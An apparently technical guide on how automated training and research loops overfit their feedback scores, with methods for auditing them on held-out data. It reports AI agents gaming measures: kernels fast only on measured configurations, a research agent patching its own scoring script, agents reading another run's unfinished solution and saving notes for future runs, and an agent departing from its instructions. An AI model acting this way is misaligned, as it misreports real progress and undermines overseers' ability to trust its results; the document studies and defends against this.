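The two scores rose together until round 3, when the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, the weakest category on the internal test. They raised the score in that category from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When the system gave equation puzzles less weight in training, their internal score fell but the leaderboard score did not. For round 4, the coordinating agent therefore asked for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the categories. The final model ranked 8th of about 4,000 entries, one point behind the leader.

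The evidence that the internal score had become misleading is fairly strong, since that score rose by nine points in round 3 while the leaderboard score rose by one. The benefit of the new instructions is much less certain. It is one leaderboard point in a single campaign that nobody has repeated, and Shi and colleagues report that random variation between training runs was already a problem in round 2. The system also fetched the leaderboard every round as part of its feedback, so the 0.86 is not an independent result. The coordinating agent already had fixed instructions to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the scores.

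The campaign also did not separate the two gaps. Shi and colleagues attribute the result to a wrong measure, which gave equation puzzles too much weight. But they also say the internal feedback came from the same distribution as the objective, in which case the agents may have overfitted the internal items. Scoring the round 3 model on fresh internal puzzles could have distinguished the two explanations.

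### A 15-item proxy for a 53-item benchmark

The proxy in *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) did more damage. Language-model agents wrote programs to find motifs, short DNA patterns to which particular proteins bind. During the search, the agents received scores on 15 synthetic datasets. Smith later tested the saved programs on a benchmark of 53 real datasets, scored by average AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

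In one run, the benchmark score rose from 0.816 for an early program to 0.844 for one from the middle, then fell to 0.699 for a late one. Meanwhile, the proxy score rose to 1.019, the highest in the study. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the proxy score must have included something besides AUROC. In related searches with other software, the programs with nearly perfect proxy scores reached only about 0.6 on the benchmark or found no motifs in real data.

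Selection alone can cause the failure, without repeated improvement, though the evidence for this depends on one program. Smith also had the model write programs in single attempts, without feedback. Proxy and benchmark scores mostly rose together, but in a pool of 114 such programs, the one with the highest proxy score did badly on the benchmark. Smith then simulated choosing the program with the highest proxy score from a random sample of N programs in this pool. The winner's benchmark score fell as N grew, because larger samples were more likely to include the bad program, which won whenever it was present. A sample of 15 includes it 13% of the time, and a sample of 57 includes it half the time. In a second pool, which had no such program, the winner's benchmark score rose with N and then levelled off.

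The 15 datasets were both few and synthetic, so these results could reflect either kind of error. Scoring the late program on 15 newly generated synthetic datasets would help distinguish the two. A high score would mean the program had exploited differences between synthetic and real data, and a low score would mean it had overfitted to the original 15 datasets.

Choosing a program with a moderate proxy score is not a reliable fix. The study's best benchmark score, 0.882, came from a run whose proxy score never exceeded 0.84, but two more runs with the same setup scored only 0.81 and 0.70 on the benchmark.

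### What a small set leaves out

Rare requests are the most obvious omission. A kind of request that makes up 1% of use is missing from 13% of random sets of 200 prompts, and one that makes up 0.5% is missing from 37%. Even when present, such requests hardly affect the score. A kind that makes up 2% of use contributes four prompts on average, so a model that fails all of them loses two points, little more than the standard error. The developer can collect 50 prompts of each important kind and report a separate score for each. If she also needs an overall figure, she can weight the scores by how common each kind is in real use.

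Larger samples do not help when the source lacks certain kinds of examples. A collection of single questions in English, for example, contains no other languages and no multi-message requests. A score can also leave out part of each answer. The refusal rate does not measure whether the model explains its refusals or still answers ordinary questions correctly.

Behaviours that training creates are the hardest to anticipate, so a test set based on the old model's failures may not cover the new model's. In *Better Call Reward*, the trained model's answers became 86 words longer on average and gained citations and legal phrasing, while their accuracy fell sharply. Tracking simple features such as length, and reading a random sample of answers from each checkpoint, can reveal such changes before anyone has written a test for them.

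### Testing a proxy before relying on it

A quick first test is to score models the developer knows are bad. Simple programs can take their place, such as one that always prints the same refusal or one that refuses any prompt containing an alarming word. If either program scores as well as a good model, the controller may steer training toward the same shortcut.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to the judge by planting known biases in it and observing how training exploits them. A developer could make her judge favour one stock phrase in a short trial run and check whether her other measures reveal the problem.

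Scores that give partial credit need particular care. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose reward for partly correct answers held steady at 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The paper recommends designing the score so that it rises only when the answer gets closer to correct. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case where a rewritten prompt raised the agreement between a model's explanations and the reference explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the wording of the reference explanations and was no more precise at identifying defects.

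The next test is whether the proxy would have led to the right decisions in the past. Companies face this problem when they judge a change to a website by clicks in the first few days, although they care about whether customers stay. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) scores such a proxy on past experiments by three criteria: the correlation between a change's effect on the proxy and its long-term effect, how often the two effects have the same sign, and how often the proxy points the wrong way within a group of users. Amudala also cites a Netflix check of 200 experiments, in which 95% of predictions from 14 days of data were consistent with the outcomes after 63 days, but only 79% of the launches they recommended were correct.

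Amudala's test shows how a high rate of agreement can mislead. The best proxies led to the right decision in all 50 simulated advertising experiments and in 29 of 30 video recommendation experiments. But the change being tested was beneficial in all 50 advertising experiments and in 29 of the video ones, so approving every change would have done equally well. The 50 advertising experiments were also random parts of one large trial, so they tested the same change 50 times.

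The past changes therefore have to include harmful ones. For the refusal controller, the developer could train a dozen models that vary in the share of refusal examples, the safety dataset and the style of refusal, including some she expects to be worse. She would then compare each with the default on both the feedback score and the pairs. If the two measures agreed on the direction of change in 10 of 12 cases, that would be encouraging, but the 95% interval for the agreement rate would be wide, from 55% to 95%. Each disagreement is worth examining, because it shows a change that a controller could use to raise the score while making the target worse.

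A proxy that passes these tests is reliable only for the amount of optimisation the tests covered. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for a theoretical agent, that maximising an imperfect proxy can improve results if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, but causes a disaster if the agent is sufficiently capable. The developer should therefore train a few test models beyond the range she plans to allow, for example with 20% and 40% refusal examples if the controller may use up to 10%. She should repeat the comparison whenever she gives the controller more freedom, such as by replacing the arithmetic rule with an AI agent.

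## Auditing the loop with data the controller does not read

Tests done before a run cover only the changes the developer thought to try. The controller may produce others, so during the run the developer also has to score the model on an audit set that the controller does not read, and compare the result with the feedback score.

### The procedure

1. Before the run, fix the evaluator, the log format, the audit dates, the failure threshold and the response to a failure.
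2. On each audit date, freeze the current best model and score it on the audit set. Calculate its gain over the starting model on both the feedback set and the audit set.
3. If the feedback gain exceeds the audit gain by more than the threshold, carry out the planned response. Otherwise change nothing.
4. When all training decisions are final, score the chosen model once on the blind set.

The evaluator includes the scoring program, the items and the grader's instructions. Askarbekuly and colleagues recorded a cryptographic hash of these files before their coding agents started, so that they could detect any later change. The controller should also be unable to alter the evaluator. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which an AI research agent rewrites its own code. One task's scoring script crashed on every test case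 if a single case failed, and one version of the agent included a patch that prevented this. The repair was sensible, but an agent with that access could also have changed the scoring in its own favour.

Agents can find held-out information in unexpected places. In experiments by Askarbekuly and colleagues, one Codex run read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database, and Claude runs twice saved notes for "future runs" in their persistent memory. The researchers then gave every run a fresh copy of the project with no history or test data.

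The threshold should allow for sampling error. Suppose the developer audits the refusal model on 400 pairs, each a harmful request and a harmless look-alike. Since the start of the run, the refusal rate on the 200 feedback prompts has risen from 80% to 92%, and the share of pairs handled correctly has risen from 70% to 72%. The gains differ by 10 points. If the starting and current models give different results on 16% of the items in each set, this difference has a standard error of about 3.4 points. With ten audits planned, a threshold of 9 points keeps the total risk of a false alarm below about 5%. The 10-point difference exceeds that threshold, so the model fails this audit.

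### When an audit becomes feedback

Audits do not affect training as long as every audit passes and nobody reacts to the results. But if a model fails and the developer returns to an earlier checkpoint, every later model depends on how an earlier one scored on the audit items. The developer keeps only models that pass, some of them partly by luck, so the audit score of the model that is kept tends to be too high.

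In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) built a system that tests each new version of a model against a preset condition, such as being two points more accurate than the old version. One mode sends the results to an address that the model's developers cannot read, and another tells them immediately whether the version passed. By their formula, checking 32 versions to within five points, with a 0.01% risk of error, takes about 2,500 items if the results stay hidden and about 6,300 if the developers see each pass or fail. A third mode releases results only until the outcome first changes, then requires a new test set and lets the developers use the old one for development.

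Replacing the audit set after every failure is safest, but a developer with few items may have to reuse it. She can then limit how much information leaks from the set by auditing rarely, releasing no scores and capping the number of reversions. Thirty pass-or-fail audits can produce over a billion different sequences of results, but only about 4,500 if the run is allowed at most three failures. After a failure, the controller should receive only a *value-free notice*, a fixed message that the run has returned to an earlier state, with no scores or examples.

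### The *Beneath the Diff* experiments

He et al. tested this arrangement on loops in which a language model (Claude Opus 4.7 in the main experiments) edits code and keeps the edits that raise a feedback score. They ran four tasks for 300 iterations each, with an audit every ten iterations and a separate blind test at the end.

| Task | Feedback score | Audit tests | Blind test |
|---|---|---|---|
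| Pretraining a small language model | Loss on held-out web text | Two other text collections | WikiText-103 |
| Instruction tuning | Win rate on 500 Alpaca prompts | MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following instructions) | Win rate on 500 Dolly prompts |
| Fine-tuning for reasoning | GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | ARC-Easy (science questions), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | SVAMP (word problems) |
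| Rewriting a prompt program | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |

Their main measure is the *faithfulness ratio*:

faithfulness ratio = held-out gain / in-loop gain

The in-loop gain is the improvement in the feedback score since the start. In pretraining, the plain loop lowered the feedback loss by 0.142 and the audit loss by 0.058, so the ratio of audit gain to in-loop gain was 0.41. In the refusal example, the ratio is 2/12, or 0.17. The ratio is unstable when the in-loop gain is small, so the difference between the two gains is a better measure for flagging an audit failure.

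He and colleagues found that the plain loop's edits became less varied in purpose, although they still changed different lines of code. In pretraining, the first 50 or so iterations mixed changes to the optimiser, the architecture and the data. By iteration 200, 74% of accepted edits adjusted the learning-rate schedule or the optimiser's settings. Many were tiny, such as lengthening the warm-up from 200 steps to 220, and improved the feedback loss without improving the audit results.

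Their remedy has three components:

- **Reweighting.** The language model drafts several edits, a program sorts them into categories such as data or architecture, and the loop favours categories that have been rare among recently accepted edits.
- **Memory.** The loop stores descriptions of the last 200 accepted edits and rejects new ones that are too similar in meaning.
- **Audit gate.** If the in-loop gain exceeds the audited gain by more than a threshold, the loop returns to the last checkpoint that passed and sends the language model a value-free notice. This happened 2.7 times per run on average.

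The table gives averages over the four tasks. The last column is the in-loop gain times the blind ratio, which approximates the gain on the blind tests.

| Method | Audit ratio | Blind ratio | In-loop gain (plain loop = 100) | Blind gain (same scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 0.44 | 0.41 | 100 | 41 |
| Plain loop, keeping the best-audited checkpoint | 0.62 | 0.57 | 91 | 52 |
| Audit gate alone | 0.67 | 0.62 | 95 | 59 |
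| Reweighting and memory, no audits | 0.71 | 0.67 | 99 | 66 |
| All three components | 0.79 | 0.74 | 98 | 73 |

The audit gate helped, but reweighting and memory helped more without reading any audit data. A plausible reason is that a reversion removes the bad edits, but the language model still tends to make the same kinds of edit. The full method closed about three-fifths of the plain loop's gap on the audit tests, with almost no loss of in-loop gain. About a fifth of the in-loop gain still did not appear on the audit tests.

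The audit gate seems to have leaked little information. Ratios fell by 0.05 from the audit tests to the blind tests for the three methods that used audit results, and by 0.03 or 0.04 for methods that did not. The slightly larger drop is what a leak would produce, but with so few runs it could be chance.

Changing the audit schedule made little difference on instruction tuning. Auditing every 5, 10 or 20 iterations gave ratios of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.77, which is within the variation between seeds, so a developer with a small audit set can probably read it less often. He and colleagues set the threshold at the 80th percentile of the differences between the two gains in the plain loop's first 30 iterations, so by construction about a fifth of those differences exceeded it. That threshold is strict enough to cause some false alarms, which is tolerable when an unnecessary reversion wastes a few five-minute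 training runs but not when it wastes a week.

He and colleagues also ran a random search, which drew from a fixed set of 200 edits the language model had written at the start. Its audit ratios were high, from 0.74 to 0.81, but its in-loop gains were only about half those of the plain loop. Multiplying the two gives random search 81% to 98% of the plain loop's gain on the audit tests. Most of the plain loop's extra progress on the feedback score therefore did not carry over to the audit tests. A high ratio is not a goal in itself, since a loop can have a ratio near 1 and improve the model very little.

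### Is a ratio below 1 evidence of overfitting?

The audit tests use different tasks from the feedback tests, as well as different items. In the reasoning task, the feedback score covers word problems, while the audit covers science questions and harder mathematics. A model could really improve by ten points on word problems and by only four on the audit tests. Its ratio would be 0.4, but the cause would be ordinary *transfer loss*, which means that improvements tend to be smaller on a different task.

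He and colleagues answer this objection with two sets of control edits, which they applied one at a time. Twelve were edits known to work, such as a standard method of encoding word order, and came from published training recipes. Their average ratio was 0.93, and the lowest was 0.82. The other eight were designed to raise only the feedback score, for example by fitting the answer format to the development questions, and their average ratio was 0.11.

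The ratio therefore separates clear successes from clear tricks, but a wide range of scores lies between the two sets of controls. Published recipes usually become standard because they help on many tests, so they should transfer unusually well. An edit that really improved only arithmetic might score 0.4. He and colleagues also ran both kinds of control only on pretraining. They tried just the known-good edits on reasoning and just the proxy-only edits on the other two tasks.

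They also point out that the difference between the gains widened during the run, whereas a fixed mismatch between tests would produce a constant difference. But the difference would also widen as the gains accumulated if each point gained on the feedback score always came with half a point on the audit. A falling ratio of audit gain to feedback gain would be better evidence. On instruction tuning, the plain loop's ratio did fall, from 0.46 after 300 iterations to 0.31 after 1,000, but the longer run used a single seed.

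The random search is more convincing because it used the same pairs of tests, and about 78% of its gain carried over. If that is the normal rate for these tests, the plain loop's ratio of 0.44 is a little over half of what real improvements would have produced. But a search's early improvements may transfer more easily than its later ones, and random search gained less than the plain loop. A fairer comparison would measure the plain loop's ratio when its in-loop gain equalled random search's.

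The plain loop therefore probably overfitted to its feedback task, but the ratio does not measure by how much. Most configurations also had only three seeds, though pretraining had five. The ratio also does not distinguish memorising items from specialising in one kind of task. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found little sign of memorisation when the feedback and selection data were random parts of one dataset. That suggests specialisation explains more of the loss than memorisation does, although their agents and tasks were different.

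A developer can reduce the ambiguity by including new items like those in the feedback set in each audit. Before the run, she can also calibrate the ratio of audit gain to feedback gain using a few changes she knows are good. If their average ratio is 0.8, a 12-point gain on the feedback set should come with a gain of about 9.6 points on the audit set, and she can measure any shortfall against that figure.

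Ratios are not always low. Srikanth and colleagues' loop proposed 99 rewrites of its research agent over eight days and accepted seven, based on scores on held-out data that the agent never saw. They treated these scores as feedback and tested the resulting agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. The final agent did better than the original on all four, and it matched or beat an agent that people had developed over two years. But a version from the middle of the run did better than the final one on two of the four.

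Srikanth and colleagues warn that one falsely accepted rewrite can derail the rest of the search, because every later rewrite builds on it. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) adds a check for this after the loop stops. It measures how much results vary between random seeds, retrains the best candidate with new seeds, and requires the improvement to exceed the variation by a fixed margin. It then tests the candidate's individual edits and removes the unnecessary ones. These steps protect against lucky training runs but do not replace new test items.

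### An economic forecasting search with a blind test

In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) applied a similar procedure at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The protocol uses four files: written instructions, an evaluator the agent may not change, one script it may edit, and a log of every attempt, including failures and crashes. After the search ends, the researcher scores the chosen script once on a holdout.

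The task was to combine 23 forecasters' predictions of euro area economic growth into one forecast. The agent, Claude Code, ran 661 experiments on data up to 2016, spread over three independent runs. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the runs had ended, so no copy existed in the agent's workspace. The figures below show how much each run reduced the typical forecast error (the root mean squared error) compared with a simple average of the forecasters.

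| Run | Search data | Holdout, 2017–2025 | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 5% | 14% |
| 2 | 49% | 19% | 26% |
| 3 | 19% | −9% | −17% |

Two runs beat the simple average on the holdout and one did worse. The faithfulness ratio was about 0.39 for both successful runs, close to the plain loop's blind ratio in He and colleagues' study. But leaving out the four quarters of the first pandemic year raises run 1's ratio to nearly 1. With only 36 quarters in the holdout, none of the improvements was statistically significant, and Shin treats the tests as descriptive.

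The log helped explain the results. The instructions told the agent to tune one existing method and not to combine it with others, but they also encouraged more radical ideas if progress stalled. All three runs drifted from the original method, and Run 3 finished by blending in a second one, which improved its search score. Earlier versions without the blend had holdout errors 1% to 2% above the simple average, while the final version's error was 9% above it. A researcher may use such comparisons to find the harmful change, but using them to choose a new winner would turn the holdout into feedback.

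Shin acknowledges that a language model may have memorized economic data from the holdout years, so the holdout may not be entirely new to the agent even when it is absent from the workspace. The evaluator also scores any script that runs, so it cannot enforce an instruction such as "do not combine methods". The log shows violations but does not prevent them.

A blind score also needs to be broken into its parts. In Askarbekuly and colleagues' second study, only two of the 107 held-out recordings were not Quranic recitation. One Codex run misclassified one of those two, which raised the run's total error score from 0.09 to 0.59 and accounted for the whole average difference between the two agents.

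### Fast kernels that failed on held-out configurations

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied a case where ordinary transfer loss is easier to rule out, because reading the code can show why a gain disappeared. Three language models wrote *kernels*, small programs that run on a graphics processor, for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. The loop kept a kernel if it ran faster on a few measured configurations, such as particular problem sizes. After the search, Gallego tested the winning kernel on one held-out configuration.

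The search produced 53 speedups of at least 5%, and 16 of them (30%) did not carry over to held-out configurations, although nobody had asked the models to exploit the benchmark. In one task, the parameter d was 2 in every measured configuration. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for that value, which made the kernel 8.1 times as fast as the original. On the held-out configuration, where d was 3, the kernel was 10% slower than the original.

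Gallego traced each failure to a cause:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Tuned to the measured configurations, with slower code elsewhere | 9 |
| Wrong answers in code that the search never ran | 2 |
| Method suited only to the measured data or sizes | 3 |
| No fault: the held-out case had no room for improvement | 2 |

The nine kernels in the first row all gave correct answers on the held-out configuration, so an audit of correctness alone would have passed them. Reading the code would not have been enough either, because one kernel had no special branch. A change that doubled its speed on the measured configurations made it three times slower on the held-out one. Two language-model auditors independently agreed on the cause in 15 of 21 cases, so the boundaries between causes are somewhat uncertain.

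The 30% figure also leaves out some kernels that passed only because the audit had leaked. The instructions for three tasks accidentally named the held-out configuration, and some models wrote code specifically for it. Gallego repeated these tasks with and without the disclosure, and all four cases of code that depended on it disappeared when the instructions did not name the configuration. Removing the disclosure usually made little difference to the held-out result, but one kernel went from 2.3 times the original speed to 0.68 times. Hiding the configuration is not enough if an agent can guess it from a short list of public standards. For the same reason, the refusal developer should write new audit prompts or sample real requests instead of using a well-known public benchmark.

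All the experiments used one type of chip, with one search per task and model. When Gallego repeated three of the searches, one of the original speedups did not recur. The failure rate is therefore uncertain, but the causes are well documented.

### Responding to a failed audit

Before changing the run, the developer should repeat the audit on a reserve batch, since even a good threshold produces occasional false alarms. If the failure recurs, she can score the model on fresh feedback-type prompts and on the closer measure to find out whether the items or the proxy are at fault. The response depends on the result:

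| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The score drops on fresh prompts of the feedback kind | Revert and redraw the feedback items |
| That score holds up, but the closer measure has stalled or fallen | Revert and change the proxy |
| The controller has altered the evaluator or obtained held-out items | Stop, discard the run and start again from a clean copy |
| The audit score no longer rises, even after a repair | Stop and keep an earlier checkpoint |
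| The audit score is still rising, but more slowly than the feedback score | Continue, and report the audited gain |
| The audit has no room to show an improvement | Replace the audit measure |

In the refusal example, suppose the model refuses 91% of fresh harmful prompts. The 92% measured on the feedback set was then nearly right, so redrawing the 200 prompts would achieve little. Instead, the developer should add harmless look-alikes to the feedback set and score the prompts in pairs. She then has to measure the starting model again on the new score, because gains on the old and new proxies are not comparable.

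Reverting to an earlier checkpoint is rarely enough. An arithmetic controller that restarts with the same prompts and rule will tend to make the same changes again. An AI agent may try something different, but the edits that caused the failure will still raise its feedback score.

The last checkpoint that passed may also contain some of the damage. With a threshold of 9 points, a difference that grows by 3 points between audits passes three times before it fails. The developer should check the earlier audit results and return to a checkpoint from before the difference began to grow. If the cause is a leak, no checkpoint made after the leak is safe. Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the affected runs of their second study, repeated them from scratch and published the discarded logs.

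A large difference between the gains does not always mean that the latest model is worse. In that study, Codex's solutions lost more accuracy than Claude Code's between the training and held-out data, but they had a lower average held-out error (0.085 compared with 0.121) on the main task of identifying and separating verses. If the audit score is still rising, reverting would lose real progress. The developer only needs to stop reporting the feedback score as the size of the gain.

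If she stops, she may choose the checkpoint with the best audit score. Choosing it this way biases that score, so she should report the checkpoint's score on the blind set.
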